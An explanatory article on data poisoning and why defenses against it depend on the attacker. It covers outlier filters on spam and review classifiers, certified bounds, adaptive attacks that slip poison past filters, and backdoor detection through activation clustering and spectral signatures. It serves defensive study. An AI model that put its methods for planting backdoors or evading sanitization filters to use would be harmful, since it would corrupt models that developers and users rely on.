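# Why defenses against data poisoning have limits and depend on the attacker

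## What data poisoning is and how a defense is tested

Data poisoning is the corruption of a machine-learning model's training data to change what the model learns. The attacker adds samples to the data or alters existing ones. The developer unknowingly trains on the corrupted data, and the resulting model behaves in some respect as the attacker wants. The earliest known attack, from 2006, worked against software that generated signatures for computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks and countermeasures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

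Poisoning also happens outside research. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations with users. It picked up offensive statements, and Microsoft took it down in less than a day. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter.

### How data gives control over a model

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters. For each training sample, a loss function measures how far the model's output lies from the desired output. The training algorithm changes the parameters in many small steps so as to lower the total loss. If $D$ is the training set, $x$ an input, $y$ its label and $f_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$, training looks for

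$$\theta^{*} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell(f_\theta(x),\, y).$$

Every sample contributes one term to that sum, so anyone who can add samples can move the minimum. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a classifier that separates photographs of dogs from photographs of parrots. Training draws a boundary between the two groups. Dog photographs labeled "parrot" pull the boundary toward the dogs, and the classifier then labels ordinary dog photographs near it as parrots.

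Developers often train a model in two phases. Pretraining starts from random parameters and uses a large, general collection of data, which for a language model is mostly text from the web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set, chosen for a task or a style of answering. Many organizations only fine-tune a downloaded pretrained model because they can't afford pretraining. Poison can enter in either phase. A hundred bad samples make up a far larger share of a fine-tuning set than of a pretraining set, but pretraining data are harder to control. Vassilev and colleagues point out that usually no single entity controls all of the data, and that many repositories are lists of links to files on other people's servers.

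### What attackers want and how much poison they have

An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the model's error on ordinary inputs. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues showed how to do this to a spam filter by sending it spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter that learned from these messages began to discard legitimate mail.

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to give the wrong output on one or a few chosen inputs. For example, the model might label one photograph of a dog "parrot" but label almost every other picture correctly.

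A backdoor is a learned behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a pattern, a word or a context. In the BadNets experiments of 2017, Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign classifier that identified ordinary stop signs correctly but labeled stop signs with a yellow sticker as speed-limit signs.

Indiscriminate poisoning usually lowers a model's accuracy on routine tests, where a developer can notice it. Targeted poisoning and backdoors leave that accuracy almost unchanged, so a compromised model can still pass its acceptance test.

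All three goals fit one mathematical form, which Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) set out in the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded*. For the indiscriminate case it reads

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; L(V, \theta^{*}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^{*} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}(D \cup D_p^{\delta},\, \theta).$$

Here $D$ holds the clean samples, $D_p^{\delta}$ the poisoned samples after a change $\delta$, $\Delta$ the changes the attacker can make, and $V$ clean samples on which the attacker measures the harm. For a targeted attack or a backdoor, the attacker instead keeps the loss on $V$ low and steers the chosen inputs, or inputs with the trigger, toward the wrong label. This is a nested optimization problem because each candidate poison changes the trained model. Solving it directly takes time that grows with the cube of the number of parameters, which is too slow for modern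 networks, so attackers approximate the solution. A defense that stops today's attacks has therefore stopped only these approximations, and somebody may find a better one.

The limits in $\Delta$ affect which kinds of poison an attacker can use. An attacker who controls the labels can mislabel samples, but one who doesn't, perhaps because the developer's staff do the labeling, needs clean-label poison. These are samples with small changes to their content and labels that look correct to a human.

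The poison budget is the amount of poison the attacker can place. Researchers usually state it as a share of the training set, $\epsilon = M/N$, with $M$ poisoned samples out of $N$. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that 1% and 5% were the most common choices. A count can reflect the attacker's work better than a share. Placing a thousand samples takes the same work whether they make up 1% of a set of 100,000 or 0.001% of a set of 100 million. In some language-model experiments, about 250 documents were enough for a backdoor at every model size tried.

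A threat model consists of the attacker's goal, budget, access and knowledge. Knowledge includes what the attacker knows about the training data, the model and, in targeted attacks, the exact input the model should misclassify. Attackers who cannot see the victim's model often train their own substitute, called a surrogate, and design the poison to work on it. In another common threat model, the victim pays an outside firm to train the model and the firm is the attacker, so the victim has no training data to check.

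### Where a defender can act

Developers can start defending against poisoning before they receive any data. They can restrict who may add or label samples, keep an audit trail of who changed what, and use cryptographic records of where each file came from. These measures suit a company with known contributors. They help much less with text scraped from millions of websites, because a record of where a page came from doesn't show whether its unknown author can be trusted.

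Filtering, also called data sanitization, removes suspicious samples before training. A filter's designers report its recall, the share of poisoned samples it catches, and its false positive rate, the share of clean samples it wrongly removes. Most filters assume that poison must differ from ordinary data to have any effect. This is roughly right, but it doesn't guarantee that a filter will catch the poison, because an attacker can make smaller changes, which do less damage but are harder to detect.

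A developer can also change the training method to limit each sample's influence. For example, the developer can cap the adjustment each sample can cause, or train many models on separate portions of the data and combine their predictions by vote.

After training, a developer can inspect the model for signs of an attack. Neural Cleanse, a method published by Wang and colleagues in 2019, searches for the smallest change that makes the model classify inputs of one class as another. If the model has a backdoor triggered by a sticker, the search tends to return the sticker, whereas in a clean model it returns a scattered change to nearly every pixel. A developer who finds signs of an attack can try to repair the model by removing parts of the network or training it further on clean data. Developers can also screen users' inputs for triggers.

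Each option needs something the defender may not have: the training data, a set of samples known to be clean, control of the training run, or the model's parameters. Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of backdoor defenses act after training and 33% during it. Few act before training, although a poisoned sample does no harm if it is kept out of the training set.

### Passing a test and having a proof

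To test a defense, researchers poison a dataset, apply the defense and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted. They should also measure accuracy on clean inputs, because a defense can lower the attack success rate simply by ruining the model. The results apply only to the attacks they tried.

A certified defense comes with a proof that no attack within a stated poison budget can change a given result. Voting among separately trained models allows such proofs, because a few poisoned samples can affect only a few of the models. Unlike a test, a proof covers attacks nobody has invented yet, but it does not apply to an attacker with a larger budget or a kind of access that the proof rules out. Most defenses have no proof, which Vassilev and colleagues call a persistent problem for countermeasures across machine-learning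 security.

When a defense has no proof, what its test results show depends on the attacker used in the test. Suppose a filter removes every sample that lies too far from the average of its class. Poison made without regard to the filter will often lie far from that average, so the filter will have excellent recall. But an attacker who knows the rule will place the poison just inside the cutoff. The damage then depends on how much harm poison can do within the region the filter accepts, which recall doesn't measure.

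An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense it will face. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang built such attacks against outlier filters by placing poisoned points close together so that they no longer looked like outliers. Tang and colleagues attacked Neural Cleanse by adding images that carried the trigger but had correct labels, which made the trigger harder to reconstruct. Both defenses had appeared effective against attackers who ignored them.

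*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) presents two defenses for models that summarize text: a filter that scores training samples by their influence on the model, and a check of the trained model for fragility caused by poisoning. With 10% of the data poisoned, the filter caught 90.4% of the poisoned samples. In an adaptive test, the attacker spread the poison evenly across the range of influence scores, and the filter caught 73.8%. The check still flagged every poisoned model, with an average score of 8.1 against a threshold of 7.5. The two defenses together therefore held, but the margin was thin and their designers ran the test themselves.

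Researchers can also favor the defender in a test by giving it more knowledge than any real defender would have. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) distinguishes a basic defender, who watches for poisoning without knowing the method or the target, from an oracle defender, who knows both. An oracle defense's success shows little about how well it would work in practice, but its failure is a serious concern because a real defender would know less.

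### How often defenses meet an adaptive attacker

In 2022, Cinà and colleagues sorted more than 70 defenses for the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* and could list only four papers with adaptive attacks that broke any of them. Together, those papers broke eight defenses, and the three on backdoors all broke Neural Cleanse. For most of the other defenses, nobody had published a serious attempt to break them. Testing was also uneven across attack types. Around fifty defenses had been tested against backdoors triggered by a fixed patch, but only eleven against triggers with a natural meaning, such as a pair of sunglasses in a face-recognition system.

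The newer figures look better. Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of backdoor-defense papers from 2018 to 2025 considered an adaptive attacker. The share was roughly 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. Yet they write in their introduction that researchers "almost never" test defenses this way. That conflicts with their count, which deserves more weight because it rests on a manual reading of every paper.

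The two surveys measured different things, so they do not show a trend. The 2022 survey listed successful attacks on published defenses, while the 2025 review counted defense papers that considered an adaptive attacker, in most cases presumably one devised by the defense's own designers. Designers have much more reason than real attackers to stop after a few failed attempts. Vassilev and colleagues want researchers who propose a countermeasure to try to break it themselves. They observe that this work is slow and that new countermeasures often look powerful until an unforeseen type of attack appears.

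Other common testing practices also make defenses look stronger than they are. Small, easy image sets are the most common in the 2025 review, and only about a fifth of its papers use ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand classes. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model and send in updates instead of data. About 30% of those papers tested only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is inherently hard to poison, and 40% used simplistic attacks. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a mean success rate over randomly chosen targets hides the fact that some inputs are much easier to poison than others. A defense that performs well on average may still leave those inputs exposed.

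### Who moves first

In a single attack, the poisoner usually acts first. Once the poison is in the dataset, it doesn't change, and the defender has the advantage of time to examine it with tools that may not have existed when the attacker wrote it. Testing a new filter against old, non-adaptive attacks is therefore somewhat useful, because it estimates how well the filter would remove poison already in existing datasets.

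A defense's advantage fades once it is published in print or in a software library, because the next poisoner can read it, run it and adjust the poisoned data until it gets past the defense. A developer could keep the defense secret, but Cinà and colleagues regard secrecy as an additional protection at most, and outsiders cannot check a secret defense for mistakes.

Systems that keep learning after release give attackers another chance to poison them with every update. Tay, the Gmail filter and VirusTotal, a service for identifying malicious software, were all systems of this kind. In VirusTotal's case, someone submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family until the service misclassified it. Vassilev and colleagues note that in all three incidents, the attackers made the poisoned data after the first release and counted on the system to retrain on it.

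### What a defense's success depends on

How much protection a defense gives depends on the model, the form of the poison and the attacker's strategy. Abad and colleagues directly measured how the model and the poison affect protection in almost 2,800 completed runs with published defenses and five published backdoor attacks.

A defense named Trap and Replace worked much better on one model than on another. In tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, it cut the attack success rate to about 7% on one convolutional network, the older standard design for images, but left the rate at about 51% on a vision transformer, a newer design.

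The results also depended on the attack. On CIFAR-100, two defenses reduced the success rate of simple, localized triggers to 1% or less and kept the models usable. Against a clean-label attack called Narcissus, the defenses that reduced the success rate most did so by cutting accuracy on clean images to single digits. One of these was Metasift, which screens data before training. Yet on ImageNet-1K, Metasift was the only defense that worked when results were averaged over the attacks, with attack success at or below 1% and accuracy between 66% and 80%. A defense that works against hard attacks can also fail against easy ones. One clustering defense left BadNets, one of the oldest and simplest backdoor attacks, with a success rate of 93.8%.

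An attacker's strategy is harder to measure because the tester has to invent it. These runs used the same ready-made attacks against every defense, so the figures do not show what an attacker could achieve by tailoring the poison to one defense.

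## Outlier filters on spam and review classifiers

An outlier filter removes samples that lie far from the rest of the data. A plain average shows how much protection this can give. Suppose a defender wants the mean of $n$ clean points, an attacker adds $\epsilon n$ poisoned points, and the defender removes every point farther than $r$ from the true mean. The attacker does the most damage by putting all the poison in one place, just inside the cutoff. The mean then moves by

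$$\frac{\epsilon n \cdot r}{n + \epsilon n} = \frac{\epsilon r}{1+\epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.03$ and $r = 10$, the shift is 0.29. Without the filter's cutoff, a single point could move the mean any distance. A smaller $r$ would reduce the shift further, but if $r$ is smaller than the spread of the clean data, the filter discards clean points too.

That spread grows with the number of features, $d$. If the features vary independently, each with variance 1, the squared distance of a point from the mean is a sum of $d$ terms that average 1, so an ordinary point lies about $\sqrt{d}$ from the mean. For $d = 10{,}000$, this is 100. A cutoff at 100 would remove about half of the clean points and still allow a shift of 2.9. Clean points have a standard deviation of only 1 along the direction the attacker chose, so the mean has moved by almost three standard deviations. The poison would be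 obvious to anyone who checked that direction alone, but the filter misses it because it measures total distance across all 10,000 directions, and ordinary noise in the other 9,999 makes a distance of 100 normal.

Text classifiers often have thousands of features. They commonly represent an email or review by counting how often each word in a fixed vocabulary occurs in it, which gives one feature per word. The Enron spam dataset has about 5,000 such features, and the IMDB dataset of film reviews, which classifiers label positive or negative, has almost 90,000.

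### A bound on the damage

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked how much harm any attacker could do to a defender who first filters and then trains. They studied indiscriminate attacks on linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and choose a class by the sign of the total. Their main example was the support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss

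$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = \max(0,\; 1 - y\,\theta^{\top}x),$$

where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The loss is zero for a sample well on the correct side of the boundary. On the wrong side it grows in proportion to the distance, with no ceiling, so one remote mislabeled sample can outweigh many ordinary ones.

The filter combined two rules. The sphere rule removes samples too far from the centroid, or mean, of their class. The slab rule measures distance only along the line between the two centroids, because differences in that direction help most to tell the classes apart. The samples that pass both rules make up the feasible set, $\mathcal{F}$.

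To bound the damage, they replaced the model's loss on new data with its average loss on the clean training data $D_c$. Adding the loss on the poisoned samples $D_p$ can only raise this figure, because a loss is never negative. The worst case for the defender is therefore approximately at most

$$\max_{D_p \subseteq \mathcal{F}} \min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} L(\theta; D_c \cup D_p) \;\le\; \min_{\theta}\left[\frac{1}{n} L(\theta; D_c) + \epsilon \max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}} \ell(\theta; x, y)\right],$$

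where $L$ is the sum of the losses. The right-hand side is much easier to compute. Once the model is fixed, the worst possible poison is just many copies of the one feasible sample with the highest loss.

Every choice of $\theta$ gives a valid upper bound, so the algorithm searches for a $\theta$ that makes the bound small. It repeatedly finds the feasible sample that the current model fits worst, then adjusts the model to fit that sample better. The samples it finds form an actual attack. The defender therefore learns both a loss that no attack on this filter can exceed and the loss that a known attack reaches. When the two are close, no other attack can do much better than the known one. For a fixed filter and a convex loss such as the hinge loss, the gap shrinks as the dataset grows.

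The bound assumes that the dataset is large enough, and the model constrained enough, for training loss and test loss to nearly agree. It also assumes that the filter doesn't discard clean samples the model needs. Calculating the bound requires the clean data, which a defender under attack doesn't have, so Steinhardt and colleagues meant it for the design stage, when a developer can try out a filter on a dataset known to be clean.

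The first experiments gave the filter the true centroids, which no poison could influence. Two of the datasets were MNIST-1-7, which contains handwritten ones and sevens, and Dogfish, which contains photographs of dogs and fish, each described by 2,048 features from a pretrained neural network. Error on both stayed at or below 4% against every attack tested, even when the poison amounted to 30% of the clean data, and the certified limits were 7% and 10%. On IMDB, however, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter had better information than any real filter would have.

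### When the defender fits the filter to poisoned data

A real defender has to estimate the centroids from the data at hand, poison included. In the averaging example this means that the cutoff region moves along with the mean. The attacker can then place the poison at distance $r$ from the shifted mean, and if $s$ is the final shift,

$$s = \frac{\epsilon (s + r)}{1+\epsilon}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad s = \epsilon r.$$

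At 3% poison and $r = 10$, the shift grows only from 0.29 to 0.30. At 30% poison it grows from 2.3 to 3.0.

The slab rule is more vulnerable because its direction depends on both centroids. An attacker who moves one centroid sideways rotates the line between them, and samples that were far outside the slab can end up inside it. Steinhardt and colleagues built such an attack with 30% poison. Error rose from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7, ten times the worst result against the filter with true centroids, and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. With 5% poison or less, they could still certify both datasets as safe.

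Few attackers could supply poison equal to 30% of a dataset, so these figures are mainly a warning about how filters fail. One remedy is to compute the filter from a small set of trusted samples. But such a set may be expensive to collect, an attacker may slip poison into it, and a filter built on so few samples may reject legitimate ones that differ from them.

### Five filters and two ways past them

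The same three researchers, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, then looked for attacks that would work with a small budget. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018; journal version 2022), they tested five filters. Each filter uses the full dataset to score every sample, then removes the samples with the highest scores.

| Filter | What the defender computes | Score of a sample |
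|---|---|---|
| L2 | The centroid of each class | Distance to the centroid of its class |
| Slab | The centroid of each class | Distance to the centroid of its class, measured along the line between the centroids |
| Loss | A model trained on all the data | Loss under that model |
| SVD | The main directions along which the data lie | Size of the part of the sample outside those directions |
| k-NN | Nothing beyond the dataset itself | Distance to the fifth-nearest neighbor |

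The defender removed 5% of each class, and the attacker could add poison equal to at most 3% of the clean data. Koh and colleagues added the filter to the attacker's nested optimization problem:

$$\max_{D_p}\; L_{0\text{-}1}(\hat\theta; D_{\text{test}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |D_p| = \epsilon |D_c|,$$

$$\beta = B(D_c \cup D_p), \qquad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta L\big(\theta; (D_c \cup D_p)\cap \mathcal{F}_\beta\big).$$

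Here $L_{0\text{-}1}$ is the share of test samples that the model misclassifies, $B$ is the procedure that fits the filter, $\beta$ is the fitted filter and $\mathcal{F}_\beta$ is the set of samples that pass it. The poison affects the result through both the filter and the model. The researchers ran each filter separately against the same poison and counted only the lowest error, so an attack had to get past all five to succeed.

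The attacks got past the k-NN, SVD and loss filters by placing the poisoned samples close together. A sample with five poisoned neighbors right beside it gets a low outlier score from k-NN, however far the group lies from the rest of the data. A tight group also pulls the main directions of the data toward itself, which lowers its SVD outlier score. Fitting one odd sample reduces a model's total training loss only slightly, but fitting a hundred nearly identical ones reduces it much more, so the model fits them and the loss on each one falls below what the loss filter would catch.

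Koh and colleagues proved that crowding poisoned samples together need not weaken an attack on a two-class SVM or logistic regression, provided the set of samples that pass the filter is fixed and convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members. In the SVM case, each sample has a gradient, which describes how its loss changes as the parameters change, and training settles where all the gradients, together with that of any penalty on the parameters, sum to zero. A sample with features $x$, label $y = \pm 1$ and positive hinge loss has the gradient $-yx$. A hundred different poisoned samples of this kind from one class therefore have the same total gradient as a hundred copies of their average, which also passes the filter. By repeating just two distinct points, one in each class, an attacker can do whatever a scattered attack can. Deleting exact duplicates helps the defender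 little, because the attacker can add a bit of noise to each copy.

Crowding doesn't defeat the L2 and slab filters, since poisoning 3% of the data can hardly move a centroid. But this stability lets an attacker predict almost exactly which samples will pass and search among them for the most harmful ones. For one of the attacks, refitting the filter during the search was only a few percentage points better than fitting it once to the clean data, because that filter is already close to the one the defender ends up with.

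The researchers developed three ways to solve this problem approximately. The influence attack moves the poison step by step in the direction that raises the test loss. The KKT attack first picks a bad set of parameters, called decoy parameters, then looks for poison whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at those parameters. The min-max attack adapts the 2017 algorithm and also uses decoy parameters, to choose poison that the corrupted model will fit well. To bring the Enron error to 17%, the influence attack took 286 minutes and the KKT attack took 27 seconds.

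The min-max attack did the most damage. With 3% poison, it raised the error on Enron from 3% to 24% and on IMDB from 12% to 29%. On Enron, each percentage point of poison added about seven points of error. Such large increases are possible because the hinge loss is unbounded. Koh and colleagues point out that if a defender could minimize the number of misclassified samples directly, an attacker with a share $\epsilon$ of the data could add at most $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$ to the training error, or about 3 points here. Developers use the hinge loss because minimizing that number is computationally very hard.

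### What the filters did achieve

Attacks designed without regard to the filters were much less effective. An earlier gradient-based attack could not raise the error on Enron above 10%, even after Koh and colleagues changed it to keep the poison within the L2 and slab cutoffs. The 2017 version of the min-max attack also stopped at 10%, because the loss filter removed its high-loss poison. Copying samples and flipping their labels was even less effective.

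Some of the five filters were more useful than others. The L2 filter was essential because without a limit on distance, an attacker can change the model arbitrarily. The slab filter reduced the damage from the influence attack by a few points on every dataset tested, a large share of the total where errors were low. The loss filter reduced the damage from the same attack by a few points on Enron. Removing the k-NN and SVD filters would not have helped the attacker.

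Regularization can be added to a filter to limit how far any single sample can move the model, using a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ on large parameters. But increasing $\lambda$ on Enron, with the poison unchanged, generally raised the error behind the L2 filter. A heavily penalized model has less freedom to fit both the poison and the clean data, so it fits the clean data worse. This also suggests that the attacks don't depend on overfitting, since regularization would then have weakened them. The loss filter was a partial exception, because more regularization changed the model and the filter then caught some poison that had previously passed.

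### How much the attacker had to know

Koh and colleagues gave their attacker the clean training data, the test set and the defender's training method. They justify this as a cautious assumption, because a system that resists a well-informed attacker also resists a less informed one. The assumption matters more when the attack succeeds, because a less informed attacker might have failed.

Some of this knowledge was less important than it seems. In further tests, the defender trained with a single pass over the data, or with the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss, without the attacker knowing. The attacks stayed effective against four of the filters. The loss filter did much better than before, because the attacker had chosen poison to have a low loss under the wrong model. An attacker who expects such a mismatch can leave a wider safety margin, but the attack then does less damage. The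 importance of knowing the data is harder to judge, since these tests changed only the defender's training. An attacker with a similar collection of emails could probably use it in place of the real training set, but the attack would presumably be weaker.

The experiments also left out human reviewers. The poisoned samples were lists of word counts, which need not match any sentence a person would write, and their labels could be plainly wrong. The researchers wanted to model datasets too large for anyone to read, where leaving out reviewers is reasonable, but it is less reasonable for a few thousand emails. At 3% of the Enron set, the attacker adds about 124 messages, and an employee who read a random tenth of the data would probably see a dozen of them.

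### Why some datasets resist

The four datasets gave very different results against the 2018 attacks.

| Dataset | Training samples | Features | Error on clean data | Highest error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | Almost unchanged |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29% |

Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the difference to how far apart the class centroids are compared with the spread of each class. On MNIST-1-7 they are far apart, so a sample close enough to the "seven" centroid to pass the filter can't look much like a one. On IMDB, tens of thousands of words have little to do with whether a review is positive. These words enlarge the region that the filter must accept, as the extra features did in the averaging example, without moving the centroids farther apart.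 An attacker can use them to build poison that passes as a positive review and still shifts the decision boundary in the wrong direction.

Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of the number of features from the effect of the distance between the classes, and Koh and colleagues leave the question open. Their attack on the full MNIST dataset provides a little more evidence: 3% poison raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7%. This task was more vulnerable than telling ones from sevens, but both have 784 features, so the number of features can't explain the difference. The greater difficulty of telling ten digits apart probably can, although the attack and the training method were different too.

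A certificate covers only the filter it was computed for, as results on the Dogfish dataset show. In 2017, error stayed at or below 4% with 30% poison, but in 2018, 3% poison raised it to 8%. The later filters used centroids estimated from poisoned data and removed only 5% of each class, whereas the thresholds illustrated in the 2017 study were set at the 70th percentile of the clean data. Dogfish also has more features than training samples, so training loss can be a poor guide to test loss, which weakens one of the two assumptions behind the bound.

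Koh and colleagues doubt that an outlier detector would protect the vulnerable datasets even if it had a perfect model of clean data. For many common distributions, including Gaussians in many dimensions, an attacker can choose samples that are each plausible but are skewed in one direction as a group. They see more promise in training methods that are provably robust, although the proofs available at the time required assumptions about the distribution of the clean data.

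### Models that a small budget cannot reach

A limited budget restricts the attacker even if there is no filter at all. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated how much poison it takes to make training end at one particular set of bad parameters, $w$. Training can settle at $w$ only if the gradients cancel there:

$$g(\text{clean}; w) + \epsilon\, g(\text{poison}; w) = 0,$$

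where $g$ is the average gradient over each group of samples. If some choice of poison satisfies this equation, $w$ is "poisoning reachable".

For logistic regression, another common linear classifier, the condition gives a simple threshold. Consider only the part of each gradient that acts along $w$ itself, which makes the parameters as a whole larger or smaller. A sample with $t = y\,w^{\top}x$ contributes $-t/(1+e^{t})$ to it. If $w$ classifies the clean data badly, most clean samples have a negative $t$ and push the parameters to shrink. The poison must push them to grow by the same total amount. But the expression never falls below about $-0.28$, whatever sample the attacker invents, so each poisoned sample can supply only a limited push. The attacker therefore needs

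$$\epsilon \;\ge\; \tau = \frac{\langle w,\, g(\text{clean}; w)\rangle}{0.28}.$$

If the clean data push with a strength of 0.1, for example, the attacker needs at least 36 poisoned samples for every 100 clean ones. Below that number, no algorithm can produce $w$. Above it, suitable poison exists as long as the attacker may use any input values. The hinge loss gives a similar threshold. Least-squares regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, has no threshold. Any amount of poison is enough because a sample with an extreme enough value can push as hard as the attacker likes.

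Lu and colleagues tested the threshold with Gradient Canceling, a refinement of the KKT attack. On a small artificial dataset, the attack reached the target parameters once the budget passed $\tau$ and failed below it. On the full MNIST dataset, they chose target parameters that would lower logistic regression's accuracy by 71 points. The threshold was 1.15, which means more poisoned samples than clean ones, and with that much poison the attack lowered accuracy by 70 points.

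Poison can do damage even below the threshold $\tau$. With a budget of 3%, far below $\tau$, the same attack moved the model part of the way to the target and lowered its accuracy by 23 points. The threshold also applies to only one exact set of parameters. Multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by a small positive number leaves every decision the same, but it brings $\tau$ closer to zero if the classifier gets all the clean samples wrong. However, weights this small require poisoned samples with enormous feature values, which a distance filter removes. A filter and a limited budget therefore work better together than either does alone.

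Much of the poison in the 3% attack had pixel values outside the range of ordinary images. Clipping the values to the normal range reduced the loss of accuracy from 23 points to 11. Another defense, Sever, removes samples with unusual gradients and has a proven guarantee under certain assumptions about the data. It recovered 10 points against the unclipped poison but fewer than 2 against the clipped version, so it mainly helped against poison that a simple range check would also have weakened.

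### Filters on a stream of data

Many spam filters learn continuously from new mail, so the order of the samples matters too. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied a logistic-regression classifier that takes one small step after each sample,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta_t; x_t, y_t),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. When a developer trains on a fixed dataset, every clean sample keeps pulling against the poison until the end. In a stream, poison that arrives after the clean samples meets no such resistance.

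The analysis begins with a powerful attacker who knows the whole data stream, can insert samples anywhere and cares only about the final model. If the defender only rejects inputs above a certain size, the attacker can bring the model within a distance $\varepsilon$ of any chosen target with a number of samples proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Each tenfold gain in precision therefore requires only a fixed number of extra samples. A stricter size limit slows the attack, but it also rejects clean data and slows learning.

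Filters based on distance to a centroid can do better or just as badly, depending on the cutoff. Wang and colleagues assumed that the defender had computed the centroids from clean data. If the cutoff is so loose that an all-zero input would pass as a member of one of the classes, the attacker again succeeds quickly, because small inputs can then point in any direction, including the one in which the attacker wants to move the model. If the cutoff excludes every sample that pushes in that direction, no number of poisoned samples will produce the target. A rule that lets attackers submit inputs but not labels can likewise stop the attack completely or hardly at all, depending on whether correctly labeled samples exist that push the model in the attacker's direction.

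Their more realistic attacker sees only past data, can insert samples only at set times, and tries to keep the error high throughout. Filters worked well against this attacker when the classification task was easy, with few dimensions and well-separated classes. The attacker had more success when the data had many dimensions and the gap between classes was narrow. This agrees with the results for fixed datasets, although here the researchers derived it from two constructed examples and then checked it by experiment.

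Wang and colleagues conclude that the slab filter may be a highly effective defense overall. It looked weaker in 2017, when an attacker with a large budget rotated the slab and brought the error on MNIST-1-7 to 40%. The results differ largely because Wang and colleagues built the filter from clean data they had set aside. A mail provider could do the same with messages its own staff have checked, but it would have to refresh that set as ordinary mail changes.

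## Finding backdoors in a network's internal representations

The filters that failed on Enron and IMDB compared samples by their raw features, which were word counts. A neural network learns its own features during training, and in 2018 two groups of researchers began using those features to look for poisoned samples.

They had in mind attacks like BadNets, the 2017 traffic-sign backdoor, in which the attacker puts a trigger on images from one class and labels them as another. In most training images, the shape of a stop sign predicts the label "stop sign", but in a few, a sticker predicts "speed limit". The network can fit both by learning the sticker as an extra feature that overrides the shape. The attack needs few poisoned images. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*,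 added 250 mislabeled images with a small mark, sometimes a single pixel. In their main tests, the networks then gave the attacker's label to between 74% and nearly 100% of test images with the same mark, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92% to 93%.

A network processes an image in layers, each of which outputs a list of numbers called activations. The activations of a late layer serve as the network's internal representation of the image. The final layer computes a weighted sum of them for each class, and the network picks the class with the highest total. When a stop sign carries the sticker, its octagonal shape still counts toward "stop sign", so the sticker has to count more heavily toward "speed limit". Training therefore tends to make the sticker shift the representation a long way in one direction. Genuine speed-limit signs show no such shift, so the poisoned samples form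 a separate group among those labeled "speed limit". Researchers call this property latent separability.

The groups separate only after training has amplified the trigger. Tran and colleagues also ran their detector on the raw pixels and found the signal too weak, because two photographs of birds differ by far more than one pixel.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, looked directly for the two groups, clean and poisoned samples. The developer trains a network on all the data, including the poison, then runs every training sample through it and records the last hidden layer's activations. The developer sorts these by class and compresses them to a few dimensions, because distances become less informative in very many dimensions. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then divides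 each class into two clusters.

The algorithm returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison, so the developer still has to decide whether one of them is suspicious. The quickest check is to compare their sizes. Clean classes split into roughly equal halves in these experiments, whereas a class with 10% poison splits into about 10% and 90%. The developer can also compute a silhouette score, which measures how much closer the points lie to their own cluster than to the other one. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as clean if it scores below a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. A slower check is to train a new network without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify the samples left out. If they are legitimate, the new network should assign most of them the label they already have. If they are stop signs with stickers, it classifies them as stop signs because it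 hasn't learned to associate the sticker with the wrong label.

In tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, k-means clustering separated the poisoned samples from the clean ones more than 99% of the time. The trigger in the reviews was a made-up signature at the end. Unlike many earlier defenses, the method needs no trusted data. It also lets a person check the clusters it flags. The average image of one flagged "speed limit" cluster was visibly a stop sign with a note stuck to it.

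### The spectral signature

Tran and colleagues gave each sample a score instead of sorting samples into clusters. Let $R(x_i)$ be the representation of sample $x_i$ and $\hat R$ the mean representation of its class. The developer finds the top singular direction $v$, which is the direction of unit length along which the representations in the class vary most, and computes

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

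If the attacker could have poisoned at most $m$ samples, the developer removes the $1.5m$ highest-scoring samples from each class and trains a new network from scratch. The removal covers every class because the developer does not know which one the attacker targeted.

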